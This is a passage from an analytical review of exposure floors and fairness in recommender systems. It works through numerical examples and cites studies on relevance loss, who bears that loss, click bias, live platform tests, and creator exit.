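| Floor for creator 2 | Recommendations | Relevance lost | Cost of one more recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 21 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 33.3% | 70 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 52.4% | 110 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 76.2% | 160 | 90 | 0.8 |

The preference fit lost per additional recommendation jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 at 110 recommendations because group 2 has run out and the platform has to start on group 1. With thousands of users with slightly different tastes, the steps would merge into a smooth curve.

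Each creator's average relevance predicts these losses poorly. Over all 210 users, creator 1 averages 0.87 and creator 2 averages 0.28. Multiplying the gap of 0.59 by 21 recommendations gives an estimated loss of 12.3 points from creator 2's floor, more than twice the actual loss. The estimate is too high because the first ten recommendations go to users who prefer creator 2, so they don't reduce preference fit, and the next 11 go to users who like creator 2 more than the average user does.

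The number of items in a category matters for a similar reason. Suppose the relevance of every item to every user is a random number between 0 and 1, so all categories have the same average, 0.5. A user's favourite among 50 items then has an expected relevance of 0.98, but their favourite among two items has only 0.67. Moving a recommendation from the large category to the small one lowers its expected relevance by about 0.31. Promoting a topic with a handful of items, like some of those on Mobile Vaani, therefore loses a lot of preference fit even if its items are as relevant on average as those in other topics.

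Floors for different categories can also compete for the same users, which increases the total loss. A 10% floor for creator 3 alone would reduce preference fit by 17.9 points, because ten of the 21 recommendations could go to group 3 at a loss of 0.8 points each. The floor for creator 2 alone would reduce it by 5.5 points, so the separate losses add up to 23.4. Applying both floors together brings the loss to 24.4, because the ten users most open to creator 3 are also creator 2's only fans.

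De Pasquale and colleagues suggest avoiding most of the loss by scaling each floor to the creator's total relevance, which is 59 for creator 2 and 1 for creator 3. If the scaled floor gives creator 2 its 21 recommendations, creator 3 needs only about a third of a recommendation, and the total loss is 5.8 points, or 3%. A minimum number of clicks would work much worse. Even if all ten members of group 3 saw creator 3, they would click only once between them, so a minimum above one click would be impossible to meet. The scaled floor assumes that demand is the only reason to show a creator, which may not hold if creator 3 is the only source of some viewpoint.

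### Which category gives way?

In the three-creator example, nearly all the exposure had to come from creator 1. Usually a platform has some choice about where to take exposure from. *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares this choice to taxation. A fairness policy taxes the categories with plenty of exposure and subsidises the others, and users bear part of the tax as lost relevance. Buyers bear less of a tax on a product they can easily replace, such as diamonds, than they would of a tax on bread. Xu and colleagues argue that well-exposed categories are also easy to replace, so a platform should take exposure from them first.

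This is a reasonable guess, since a category that fills most lists probably reaches many people who only slightly prefer it. But it can be wrong. Creator 1 has 95% of exposure, yet switching any one of its users to another creator lowers preference fit by at least 0.5. A platform that has relevance scores for individual users can compare the gaps directly instead of guessing.

Xu and colleagues also show that many common fairness measures belong to one family, with a parameter t that sets how a loss of relevance in one category trades off against a gain in another. Suppose one category's recommendations have four times the total relevance of another's. With t = 1, the fairness score stays the same if the first category loses four points of relevance and the second gains one, although users lose three points overall. With t = 2, the first category could lose 16 points for the same one-point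 gain. An operator who picks a standard fairness measure is therefore also choosing how much relevance to give up for a gain in fairness.

### Diverse tastes lower the cost

Creator 2's first ten recommendations were free because ten users preferred creator 2. If tastes are diverse enough, exposure floors can be free for every item. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, study when this happens. In their model, a platform shows each user one item, chosen at random with probabilities p(i, j) for user i and item j. The relevance of the item to the user is w(i, j). The benefit to each side is

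U(i) = [Σ over items j of p(i, j) · w(i, j)] / [largest w(i, j) for user i]

I(j) = [Σ over users i of p(i, j) · w(i, j)] / [Σ over users i of w(i, j)]

A user who always gets their favourite item has a U of 1, and an item that everyone sees has an I of 1. Item fairness is the lowest I of any item, so exposure to interested users raises it more than exposure to indifferent ones. The platform makes the lowest U of any user as high as it can while reaching a chosen fraction of the highest possible item fairness. Greenwood and colleagues define the price of fairness as the relative fall in this lowest U when item fairness is at its maximum.

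The table gives the price of fairness for different mixes of users when there are two items, A and B, and each user values their favourite at 0.9 and the other at 0.1.

| Users who prefer A | Price of fairness |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 100% | 44% |

If half of users prefer item A and half prefer item B, the platform can show everyone their favourite, and both items do as well as they can. If everyone prefers A, each appearance of B gives somebody their less preferred item. Greenwood and colleagues prove that when there are exactly two types of user with opposite preferences, the loss of preference fit always grows as one type comes to dominate, for any number of items. With more than two items, some fit may be lost even when users are evenly split, because an item that is everybody's second choice also needs exposure.

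Some research concludes that platforms should set item fairness targets for the whole population rather than for separate sub-markets. If a music service had to give each genre 10% of exposure among jazz fans and 10% among metal fans, it could no longer meet its jazz targets just by showing jazz to the people who like it.

To test the theory on real data, Greenwood and colleagues built a prototype that recommends computer science papers from arXiv, an online archive of preprints. It compares each new paper's abstract with those of an author's earlier papers, giving rare words more weight, and uses the highest similarity as the relevance score. The pool contained 14,307 papers from 2020 and 20,512 authors. Without a fairness requirement, over 47% of papers had practically no chance of reaching a reader, even with as many readers as papers.

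In each of ten runs, the researchers drew 200 papers and 500 authors at random. On average, the worst-off reader lost fairly little until the requirement reached about 90% of maximum item fairness, and then the loss rose steeply. The loss tended to be higher when all 500 authors came from one cluster of similar researchers. The pattern was similar in smaller tests in which items benefited from exposure regardless of who saw them.

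Measuring the loss for the worst-off reader is a strict test, since the average reader can't lose a larger share. However, similar wording is only a rough stand-in for interest. The similarity scores did predict which papers an author would later cite, but they explained only about 9% of the variation. Each reader also got just one recommendation, and Greenwood and colleagues left longer lists to future work.

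### Ten recommendations instead of one

In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) tested lists of one, five and ten items on three datasets. Two contained real data: MovieLens, with 943 users and 1,680 films, and a sample of Amazon reviews, with 10,000 users and 10,000 products. For these, they trained a neural network to predict how relevant each item was to each user. The third, SimRec, was an artificial market with 1,000 users and 1,000 items.

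The researchers gave every item an exposure floor, expressed as a fraction of the highest minimum that any set of lists could give all items. They assumed that users pay equal attention to every position, so an item's exposure was the number of lists that contained it. They used fast approximate methods as well as two slower programs, Gurobi and SCIP, that can find the exact optimum for problems of moderate size.

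With one recommendation per user, average relevance hardly changed as the floor rose. With ten recommendations, it fell by 15 to 25% at the highest floor, depending on the dataset. Seputis and colleagues also report a wider range of 10 to 30% for lists of five or ten.

The result for single recommendations is less informative than it looks. MovieLens has more films than users, so with one slot per user some films must go unseen. The best possible minimum is therefore zero, and the floor has no effect. The other two datasets have equal numbers of users and items, so the best possible minimum is one appearance. Because appearances are whole numbers, every floor above zero requires one appearance per item, and the curve has to be flat from there on. Only the step from no floor to some floor is evidence of how much preference fit is lost. That loss was small, so the researchers could match every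 item to a different user without losing much relevance.

Why would longer lists cost more? People with different favourites often share their second and third choices, as in this example with three users and three items:

| User | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

With one recommendation per user, everyone gets their favourite, and the three items have equal exposure with no loss of relevance. With two, the preference-only lists contain X three times, Y twice and Z once, so the platform has to replace one X with a Z to equalise them. Changing user 2's list loses the least relevance, lowering the total of 5.1 by 0.5, or 10%. With three, every user sees all the items and the loss is zero again. The loss therefore depends on how much users' choices overlap at the point where the list ends, and doesn't always grow with the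 length of the list. Real lists end long before they cover the catalogue.

The two papers are therefore consistent. They agree about single recommendations, and Seputis and colleagues attribute the loss in longer lists to a lack of diversity in what users want, the same mechanism that Greenwood and colleagues describe. Greenwood and colleagues measure the loss for the worst-off user and credit items for reaching interested readers, whereas the 15 to 25% loss is an average over all users, with a minimum exposure requirement that doesn't depend on users' interest.

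Both sets of results also fit the curve of preference loss. In a sample of 500 users and 500 products from the Amazon data, a floor at half the maximum lowered relevance by about 5% with ten recommendations per user. The comparison with 15 to 25% at the full floor is rough, because the samples and the optimisation goals differ. But if it is approximately right, raising the floor from half to full lowers relevance at least twice as much as raising it from zero to half. A platform may therefore avoid much of the loss by stopping at 80 or 90% of full equality.

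These percentages are probably too high for a policy that covers only a few broad topics. Seputis and colleagues set floors for hundreds or thousands of individual items, including ones that almost nobody wants. A floor for a whole topic lets the platform choose the item in that topic that suits each user best. The assumption of equal attention could bias the results in either direction. If people look mostly at the top of a list, a platform can move exposure by reordering the list without removing anything, which would reduce the loss. But the preference-only lists would also start out more unequal, which would increase it.

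### Who bears the loss?

Under the 10% floor in the three-creator example, average relevance falls by 13%, but the whole loss falls on 32 of the 210 users. Of these, 21 get a recommendation that is worthless to them, and 11 see relevance drop from 0.9 to 0.4. Under equal exposure, 70 people get nothing of value. Over a month of visits, a platform can rotate the bad recommendations so that everyone in groups 1 and 2 gets a few. It has to do this deliberately, because total relevance under the 10% floor is the same whether creator 3's 21 recommendations all go to group 1, all go to group 2, or alternate between them.

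Seputis and colleagues sorted users into groups, for example by favourite film genre, to look for such differences. When they optimised the lists for the average user or for the worst-off individual, relevance was 20 to 40% lower in disadvantaged groups than in advantaged ones. To narrow the gap, they minimised the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the losses of the worst-off fraction of groups. They set this fraction to 5% in their solver tests. None of their datasets had more than 18 groups, so this is less than one group, and the method minimises the loss of whichever group loses most. They report that it improved results for the worst-off groups without a meaningful loss for the others.

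Minimising the total loss tends to concentrate it on people with broad tastes. In the three-creator example, all of creator 2's extra recommendations go to group 2, because its members like creator 2 a little. Farastu, Mattei and Burke point out in *Who Pays?* (2022) that some methods deliberately apply fairness policies more strongly to users with diverse interests, who may then have a reason to hide those interests. If the members of group 2 ignored creator 2 until their predicted relevance fell from 0.4 to 0.1, they would look exactly like group 1, and the platform would have no reason to prefer them for the 11 extra recommendations. Group 1 would probably get about half of these and lose 0.8 on each. The total loss would rise, but group 2 would lose less.

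Item fairness can greatly reduce preference fit for new users if the platform knows nothing about them and assumes that their tastes are the average of everyone else's. Greenwood and colleagues show this for the case where item fairness is at its maximum. Suppose that half of the known users value three items at 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the other half value them in the reverse order. The platform then assumes that a new user values them at 0.505, 0.1 and 0.505. The fairness requirement forces the platform to show the middle item to someone. A known user would lose 90% of their best possible relevance, but the platform estimates that a new user would lose only 80%, so it shows the item to the new user. The new user actually has the same tastes as one of the two groups, and so also loses 90%. The loss approaches 100% as the middle item's value approaches zero. Without a fairness requirement, the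 platform could alternate between the two outer items, and a new user would lose at most about half.

This danger did not appear in the test with arXiv papers, where the researchers treated a random 10% of readers as unknown. The worst-off among them already did so badly without item fairness that adding it made little difference. New users may still be more sensitive to unfamiliar content for other reasons. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds that people with short or unstable histories consistently reach the point of too much novelty sooner than people with long ones, so a uniform policy harms them more. A platform could spare new users until it has better estimates of their tastes, but established users would then bear more of the loss.

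### Fixing the loss and letting exposure vary

A platform can also set a maximum loss in preference fit, then give neglected categories as much exposure as that limit allows, as with the NDCG limits that Biega and colleagues tested. *FAIRGate* (Jain, Ayiku and Fletcher, 2026) applies such a limit to every list. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses summary figures about the list to pick from five fixed policies: add little-known items, balance the genres, cap the dominant genre, stay close to the user's usual mix, or leave the list alone. The model then proposes limits and priorities for swapping items. Ordinary code makes the swaps, and a final check rejects the new list if it loses too much relevance or moves too far from the user's usual mix of genres.

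Jain and colleagues tested the system on ten-film lists for 1,000 MovieLens users. Coverage of little-known films rose from 0.106 to 0.128, and the Gini coefficient across genres fell from 0.692 to 0.667. The delivered list satisfied the policy selected for it in 61% of cases, compared with 9% for a version that always tried the policies in the same order. Average NDCG loss was 1.9%, compared with 3.7% for the fixed-order version.

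The evidence on accuracy is thin. The 1.9% loss conflicts with the paper's main comparison, in which the new lists have a slightly higher NDCG than the original ones. Jain and colleagues hid one film per user and checked whether it appeared in the user's list. It did for 53 of the 1,000 users before the changes and 56 after. A difference of three users is too small to show whether the lists got better or worse. They also don't report how large the loss budget was.

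The case for letting a language model choose the policy is no stronger. The model could pick several policies per request, but it made the policy for little-known films its main choice only once in 1,000 requests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in their coverage came from that policy. The model's choice matched the policy that had worked best on earlier data 29% of the time, compared with 45% for the fixed order. The fixed order also divided exposure more evenly between genres, with a Gini coefficient of 0.658.

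A loss budget doesn't depend on a language model, though, and its effect depends heavily on whether it applies to each user or to all users together. In the three-creator example, a total budget of 3%, or 5.7 points, is enough to give creator 2 a 10% share, with almost nothing left for creator 3. A budget of 3% per user, which is how FAIRGate applies it, would change nothing, because even the least harmful swap reduces a user's relevance by more than half. In a ten-item list, a swap near the bottom loses much less relevance, so a per-user budget allows some swaps. It protects each user from a very bad list but doesn't guarantee any category a particular amount of exposure.

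## Does a departure from predicted preferences leave users worse off?

The losses in the previous section are falls in relevance scores, so they indicate harm to users only to the extent that the scores reflect what users want. A preference-only ranking is a model's prediction of what people want, based on their reactions to the items earlier rankings showed them rather than to everything available. The prediction can be wrong because the model predicts badly, because position influenced the clicks it learned from, or because people click on things that they don't value on reflection. Better data can correct the first two errors. Correcting the third is more contentious because it means claiming that users' own behaviour misrepresents what they value.

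### Prediction error

Muskaan and colleagues measured how far each policy departed from the preference-only ranking, which they treated as the ideal. But the classifiers used to produce that ranking were wrong about a quarter of the time, even for the two groups of callers in the test.

Suppose that callers like half of all items, and that a classifier is equally accurate for the items they like and the ones they don't. If a policy replaces an item the classifier approved with one it rejected, the predicted loss is one liked item. With 75% accuracy, the caller would like the approved item with probability 0.75 and the rejected one with probability 0.25, so the expected loss is only half a liked item. With 56% accuracy, the figure for one of the groups left out of the test, the expected loss is 0.12 of a liked item. With 44% accuracy, the figure for another of those groups, callers would gain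 from the swap on average. This is only an illustration, because the Mobile Vaani system never used rejected items, but a similar discount applies to any loss calculated from noisy predictions.

A poor model can also make a loss to users hard to detect. If it gives every item the same score, no exposure policy seems to reduce preference fit, however strong users' tastes are.

For exposure policies, it matters whether prediction errors favour some content over the rest. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao et al., 2026) reports that ranking models at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, tended to predict too little engagement for new content and too much for old. The models relied heavily on each item's engagement history, which new items don't have. Randomly hiding parts of that history during training made the models rely more on the content itself.

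*Cold-Starting Podcast Ads and Promotions with Multi-Task Learning on Spotify* (2026) describes a live test of podcast promotions in more than 180 markets. A better model raised streams per impression by about 7% for the most popular podcasts and by up to 60% for unpopular ones. Listeners were more willing to play little-known shows than earlier results suggested, provided that the right listeners saw them. Apparent low demand for a neglected category may therefore be partly due to poor matching, which a platform can fix without setting a quota.

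### Clicks depend on position

Even a model that predicts clicks perfectly can be wrong about what people want, because people can't click on what they haven't seen. Suppose 1,000 readers open the same news page, where 300 would want to read article A and 500 would want to read article B. A is in position 1, where everyone looks, and B is in position 10, where 28.9% look under logarithmic weights. A gets 300 clicks and B gets about 145.

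A model that treats raw click rates as relevance gives article A a score of 0.30 and article B a score of 0.145. Based on these scores, an exposure policy that swaps the two articles to put B at the top loses 0.11 units of position-weighted relevance per list, but readers actually gain 0.14 units.

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each click by the probability that the user saw the item, known as the propensity. B's 145 clicks divided by 0.289 give about 500, and A's 300 divided by 1 remain 300. For T users, the estimate of an item's relevance is

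estimate = (1/T) · Σ y(t)/p(t)

where y(t) is 1 if user t clicked and 0 otherwise, and p(t) is the probability that the user looked at the item. Let r(t) be 1 if the user would want the item and 0 if not. A user who looks clicks exactly when r(t) is 1, and a user who doesn't look never clicks. The proof that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, then takes two lines:

E[y(t)/p(t)] = p(t) · r(t)/p(t) + (1 − p(t)) · 0 = r(t)

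E[estimate] = (1/T) · Σ r(t), the fraction of users who want the item

Morik and colleagues point out that this holds for any sequence of rankings, even when each ranking depends on earlier clicks. They also apply the same weights when training a model that makes personalised predictions.

The proof requires that every item have some chance of being seen. If an item never appears in the list, p(t) is zero and no formula can recover the demand for it. Morik and colleagues suggest occasionally promoting such items at random. An exposure floor can serve the same purpose if it reaches individual items.

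The propensities also have to be accurate. If only 15% of readers looked at position 10, B would get 75 clicks, and dividing by the assumed 0.289 would give 260, which wrongly leaves A ahead. And the method can't correct for people who click on the top result just because it is at the top, since it counts everyone who clicks as wanting the item.

Even if a method is correct on average, any single estimate can still be inaccurate. If only 1% of the 1,000 readers looked at B's position, B would get five clicks on average, each counted as 100, for an estimate of 500. But B could easily get three or seven clicks, which would make the estimate 300 or 700.

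In Morik and colleagues' news simulation, the correction removed nearly all of the error in raw click counts. But the simulated readers met every condition of the proof, so the result confirms the mathematics but can't be used to estimate how much error would remain on a real platform.

### What people click and what they value

Inverse-propensity weighting recovers what people would click on if they saw everything, but it doesn't measure whether those clicks are good for them. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) recounts a test in which a bug made Bing's search results much worse. Queries per user went up because people had to search more often to find what they wanted, so anyone who took queries as a sign of satisfaction would have mistaken the bug for an improvement.

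Platforms have tried to match recommendations more closely to what people value by asking them, or by looking at what they do later. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a ranking model that also learns from users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires. In a live test on 5.1% of a video platform's traffic, both reported satisfaction and watch time increased. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system at Spotify that ranked content by early signs that a listener would form a lasting habit. The paper reports a substantial improvement in a two-month test on hundreds of millions of users.

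These tests show that a platform can depart from a click-based ranking and leave users better off, but not that it should move towards equal exposure. Someone who regrets spending an hour on celebrity gossip might still have preferred football, or no screen time at all, to local politics.

### What happened in live tests

Since relevance scores have these weaknesses, the best evidence comes from giving some users different lists and observing what they do. In an early study, *Towards a Fair Marketplace* (2018), Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues instead used music streaming logs to estimate how listeners would have responded to policies that gave artists fairer exposure. They found large gains in fairness without a noticeable decline in satisfaction. They also proposed a policy that adapts to each listener's tolerance for content recommended for fairness.

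Later researchers had access to live platforms. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes how Klimashevskaia and colleagues re-ranked recommendations on a film streaming service for several months, matching the mix of popular and less popular films to each user's history. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) reports that less popular films gained exposure and the click-through rate did not fall. This is an easy case, because users who mostly watched hits still got mostly hits. The 2023 survey also describes a music user study in which the popularity of the recommendations influenced what people chose but had no significant effect on their satisfaction. It calls for studies with more participants.

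Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested a less selective boost on a short-video platform with billions of users. They replaced each video's predicted chance of being watched to the end with a random draw around that prediction. The draws varied more for videos whose predictions were less certain, so new and obscure videos sometimes got a high score. The test ran for six weeks with 0.3% of traffic in each group. Positive interactions rose by 1.5% for videos less than an hour old and by 2.6% for those up to three days old. Users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users grew over the six weeks.

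The satisfaction measure in that test is a model's prediction of how users would answer a survey. Su and colleagues also suspect that people who watch short videos like fresh ones. If so, the gain came from correcting an error in the old ranking, and a policy that promoted another kind of unpopular content might not produce the same gain.

In a longer comparison, Pinterest showed one group of users only content from before the experiment began. The other group also saw new content, and Pinterest randomly removed an equal amount of its other content to keep the two pools the same size. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that showing new content reduced engagement at first, but that the later gain in retention outweighed this loss. In 2025, the group with new content had 18.5% more successful shopping sessions, more than five times the gain for other sessions in North America. The benefit for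 all sessions there was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024.

This is good evidence that people value new content, but weaker evidence for forcing it into lists, because the comparison group had no new content. Pinterest also launched changes only if they stayed within strict limits on lost engagement, so the published results leave out the changes users disliked most.

Another test supports the suspicion that offline measures overstate the harm of unfamiliar content. *NEXT* (2026) describes a system that uses an AI model to suggest videos that follow logically from what a person has watched. In a several-week live test on a platform with about 100 million users, people saw 0.51% more distinct videos and watched for 0.53% longer. Measures such as NDCG would have scored many of these suggestions lower, because they give higher scores to recommendations that repeat what users did before.

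### When users lost

Su and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests of exploration often find that engagement stays the same or falls. In *Online Matching* (2023), a video platform used 6% of its user traffic to try out one tenth of a pool of roughly ten million fresh videos, and overall engagement fell by only 0.05%. That figure includes everything else people watched, so they could have disliked the exploratory videos considerably more than it suggests.

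The loss was much larger when researchers made the selection of new content worse. In *The Price of Isolation* (2026), one group of viewers could get new posts from only 10% of creators, while a reference group could get them from 70%. Views of new posts fell by 1.2% in the first group, but views of at least ten seconds fell by 16.7% and completed views fell by 19%, so completions per view were about 18% lower. Viewers made up for some of this with established content, which they completed 0.5% more often. Exposure alone would barely have shown that people were much less interested in the new posts they got. The calculations for small categories in the previous section suggest that the same could happen under an exposure floor for a category with few items.

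Ignoring individual tastes can do even more harm. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on about 900,000 Spotify users in seventeen countries. Some users got podcast recommendations based on their music listening, while others got podcasts that were popular in general. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%, so removing it would reduce them by about 22%. It made each person's listening 11.5% less diverse but increased diversity across the whole population by 6%. A platform that only wants exposure to be more even across all its users may therefore partly achieve this by personalising better.

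People's preferred mix of content also changes with the situation. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a live test at Spotify that adapted the shares of music and podcasts on a user's homepage to the context. Users streamed for longer than they did when the shares were based on their last 90 days of listening. If a person's own average is the wrong mix for a particular moment, a fixed quota in every list will probably be worse. This is a reason to meet exposure targets over many lists rather than in each one.

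None of these tests gave categories equal exposure, and most shifted only a small share of it. For example, *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) reserves 2% of exposures on a video platform for recommendations that benefit creators, and treats daily users and watch time as constraints. The live results support modest boosts for items that a user has some chance of liking, but they don't show what would happen with a shift as large as the one that equal exposure required on Mobile Vaani.

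Averages can also look better once dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 1,000 people each watch ten videos a day, and a new policy annoys 100 of them into watching only five. The average falls to 9.5. If those 100 people then quit, the average among the remaining users returns to ten, even though the platform has lost a tenth of its audience. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) points out that developers usually test a new algorithm soon after building it, before user arrivals and departures have reached a new balance. A test should therefore run long enough for dissatisfied users to leave, and keep counting them after they do.

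### The case for respecting what users choose

Someone who skips opera ten times has given the platform fairly clear evidence of their preference. Inverse-propensity weighting doesn't change this, because the person saw the opera and declined. A better model would recommend less opera. An operator who still insists that opera is good for this person is overruling their choice rather than correcting errors in the data.

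The main objection to overriding users' predicted preferences is that defenders of the policy can explain away any response. They can take clicks on the promoted content as evidence that the policy has broadened users' horizons, and skips as evidence that users have narrow tastes and need more of it. The same reasoning would justify promoting a sponsor's products or a government's speeches as readily as minority viewpoints. The operator may also benefit from the override, for instance when a provider has paid for exposure, while the users who lose time and attention had no say.

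Recommendations can also harm users in ways that relevance scores don't capture. Muskaan and colleagues warn that hearing opposing views can make people disengage or become hostile. They believe Mobile Vaani reduced this risk through a respectful tone and careful selection by moderators, which an algorithm for allocating exposure can't supply on its own. People also differ in how much unfamiliar content they can tolerate. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* argues that standard fairness measures largely miss the strain of unfamiliar content because they record which items got exposure, not how users experienced it.

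The preference-only ranking isn't the user's choice either, because the operator decided how much a reply counts compared with a like, and users chose only from what it showed them. This is a good reason not to treat every departure from the ranking as harm, but it doesn't show that any particular alternative is better for users. If the ranking misrepresents what they want, the obvious remedy is to find out what they do want by showing them a wider range of content and asking what they think of it.

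A platform can also test the claim that people would value something on reflection. It can assign an exposure floor to a random group of users, ask all users some weeks later how satisfied they are, and count how many have left. It should decide beforehand which results would make it drop the policy. If users are worse off, the floor may still be justified by its benefits to creators or to public debate, but its supporters would then have to say that they are asking users to accept a loss.

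Some methods leave the decision with the user. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a five-week test on tens of millions of members of a streaming service. Short explanations of why a title might appeal to someone shifted viewing towards titles they hadn't seen before by 0.2%. Visits in which people found something to play also rose, by 0.3%. Explanations move much less exposure than a quota can.

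Users could also be allowed to opt out of a category, but everyone else would then have to see more of it. If a category must get 10% of all exposure and a fifth of users, with average usage, opt out, it needs 12.5% of the exposure among the remaining users. The total loss could still be small if the users who opt out are those who like the category least, because a controller that accounts for individual relevance would rarely have shown it to them anyway.

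## What happens when creators and the ranking model respond?

The losses calculated so far assume that the catalogue and the model's estimates don't depend on what the platform shows. Over several months, both change in response. The recommender retrains on clicks from its own lists, and creators decide whether to keep publishing based partly on the audience those lists gave them. Both processes can shrink a small category further. An exposure floor can slow them, but it also gives creators new ways to game the system.

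### Retraining on the recommender's own lists

Suppose 30% of 1,000 users would click on a local news item and 20% would click on a celebrity item. The model starts with a low estimate for the local item, so it shows that item to 100 users and the celebrity item to all 1,000. The items get 30 and 200 clicks. Training procedures often count everyone who didn't click as uninterested, including people who were never shown the item. The local item's estimated appeal is then 30 out of 1,000, or 3%, against 20% for the celebrity item. If the platform responds by showing the local item to only ten users next month, the item gets three clicks and its estimate falls to 0.3%, even though 30% of users would still click on it.

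Excluding users who never saw the item would correct this estimate. But like the correction for click bias, it can't help an item that never appears on any list.

A fairness target doesn't necessarily break this loop. In *LTP-MMF*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 rounds of interaction between 512 users and a recommender that always found the best compromise between predicted preference and exposure for the worst-off provider. A provider here is whoever supplies a group of items, such as a brand or a games publisher. The model updated its predictions after every round. The shorter the lists, the less exposure the worst-off provider had over the whole run. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model treating unseen items as unwanted. But longer lists offer more exposure to begin with, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of retraining.

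Their method, LTP-MMF, gives each item i from provider p this score for user u:

score(u, i) = ŝ(u, i)/T − μ(p) + Δ(u, i)

ŝ is the predicted click rate and T is the number of users between one retraining and the next. μ works like the shadow prices described earlier: it falls for providers that are short of exposure, which moves their items up. Δ is an exploration bonus, which is larger when the model has less evidence about the user and the item.

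The bonus follows a standard rule called the upper confidence bound, which ranks items by the highest value they could plausibly have. If we ignore μ, an item with an estimated click rate of 0.3 and a margin of error of 0.4 scores 0.7, while an item with an estimate of 0.5 and a margin of 0.05 scores 0.55, so the less certain item ranks first. Its margin shrinks once enough users have seen it. It then drops back if its click rate really is 0.3, but stays on top if the rate is 0.6.

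### LTP-MMF's guarantee and results

Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the method's regret, which is the gap between its total result and that of a planner who knows every user's preferences and who will visit. For N users in total, the part of the limit that concerns fairness grows like N/√T, and the part that concerns accuracy grows roughly like √(NT). A longer interval between retrainings therefore helps fairness and hurts accuracy. If T grows with the square root of N, both parts grow like N to the power of 3/4, so the average gap per user shrinks, by about half for every 16-fold increase in users. If T stays fixed, the limit on the average gap never reaches zero. (The paper calls the overall bound sub-linear but prints it as N ln N, which grows faster than N. The two separate parts are the better guide.)

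The method also restarts its exposure count at every retraining, so the retraining interval is also the planning horizon. In tests with 64 to 1,024 users per interval, the combined result was best at 512.

The table shows some of the results on Yelp business reviews and Amazon beauty products. "Worst-off" is the worst-off provider's exposure as a fraction of its exposure cap; the cap is slightly above the provider's share of the catalogue. hLinUCB explores but has no fairness target. P-MMF is the fairness part of LTP-MMF without the exploration bonus.

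| Method | Yelp, 5 items: clicks | Worst-off | Yelp, 20 items: clicks | Worst-off | Beauty, 5 items: clicks | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hLinUCB | 0.685 | 0.000 | 0.661 | 0.000 | 0.588 | 0.000 |
| FairCo | 0.569 | 0.271 | 0.606 | 0.283 | 0.502 | 0.227 |
| P-MMF | 0.581 | 0.225 | 0.648 | 0.390 | 0.505 | 0.452 |
| LTP-MMF | 0.621 | 0.386 | 0.704 | 0.327 | 0.505 | 0.468 |

Exploration without a fairness target left the worst-off provider with no exposure. Adding exploration to a fairness target helped a great deal on Yelp with short lists, where both clicks and the worst-off provider's exposure rose. With lists of 20 items, clicks rose but the worst-off provider lost exposure. On the Amazon data, exploration made little difference.

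In a separate test on games from the Steam store, the version with exploration did worse than the version without it for the first 25 rounds and better on both measures afterwards, so a platform that ran only a short trial would probably have rejected exploration.

The "clicks" in these tests are scores from a model that Xu and colleagues trained on the first 80% of each log. If past lists had already hidden some providers, the model would score them too low, and the tests would use those scores as the ground truth. The researchers also removed providers with fewer than five items, which made up 51% of providers in the beauty data. These are the providers that retraining is most likely to hide, so the tests could understate both the problem and the benefit of solving it.

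If a platform fills a category's guaranteed places with its highest-scoring items, the model gets no feedback on the others. Spreading some of the exposure across items in the category whose scores are less certain would address this, but it would reduce preference fit somewhat in the short run.

### When creators stop producing

An initially wrong estimate of a category's appeal can become right if creators leave. In the earlier example where every item's relevance is a random number between 0 and 1, a user's favourite among ten items has an expected relevance of 0.91. If eight of the ten creators leave, the favourite among the remaining two has an expected relevance of 0.67. The category is now less appealing, and better measurement can't reverse that.

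De Pasquale and colleagues add this kind of exit to their example with three creators and 210 users. The chance that a creator stays is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 · (exposure − 0.10)))

where exposure is the creator's share of all recommendations. The curve is steep: a creator with 5% of exposure almost certainly leaves, and one with 15% almost certainly stays.

Without a floor, creator 2 gets only the ten users in group 3, or 4.8% of exposure, and has a 0.5% chance of staying. Creator 2's relevance to group 3 is 0.9 today, but once creator 2 leaves, the group's best remaining option is creator 1, with a relevance of 0.2. De Pasquale and colleagues calculate expected future relevance by multiplying each creator's relevance by its chance of staying. The table shows the results for different floors.

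| Creator 2's exposure | Chance that creator 2 stays | Group 3's best expected relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% (no floor) | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 11% | 73% | 0.66 |
| 12% | 88% | 0.79 |
| 15% | 99% | 0.89 |

A floor exactly at the threshold gives creator 2 only an even chance of staying. A slightly higher floor makes a large difference, raising the chance to 88% at 12% of exposure. But if creators reconsider every month, a creator with 12% of exposure has only a 22% chance of still being there after a year, compared with 92% for one with 15%.

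### How much depends on the threshold?

The result depends heavily on the assumed 10% threshold. If the same curve were centred on 3%, creator 2 would have an 85% chance of staying even without a floor. If it were centred on 20%, creator 2 would almost certainly leave even with a 12% floor, and users would still get recommendations that fit their preferences less well.

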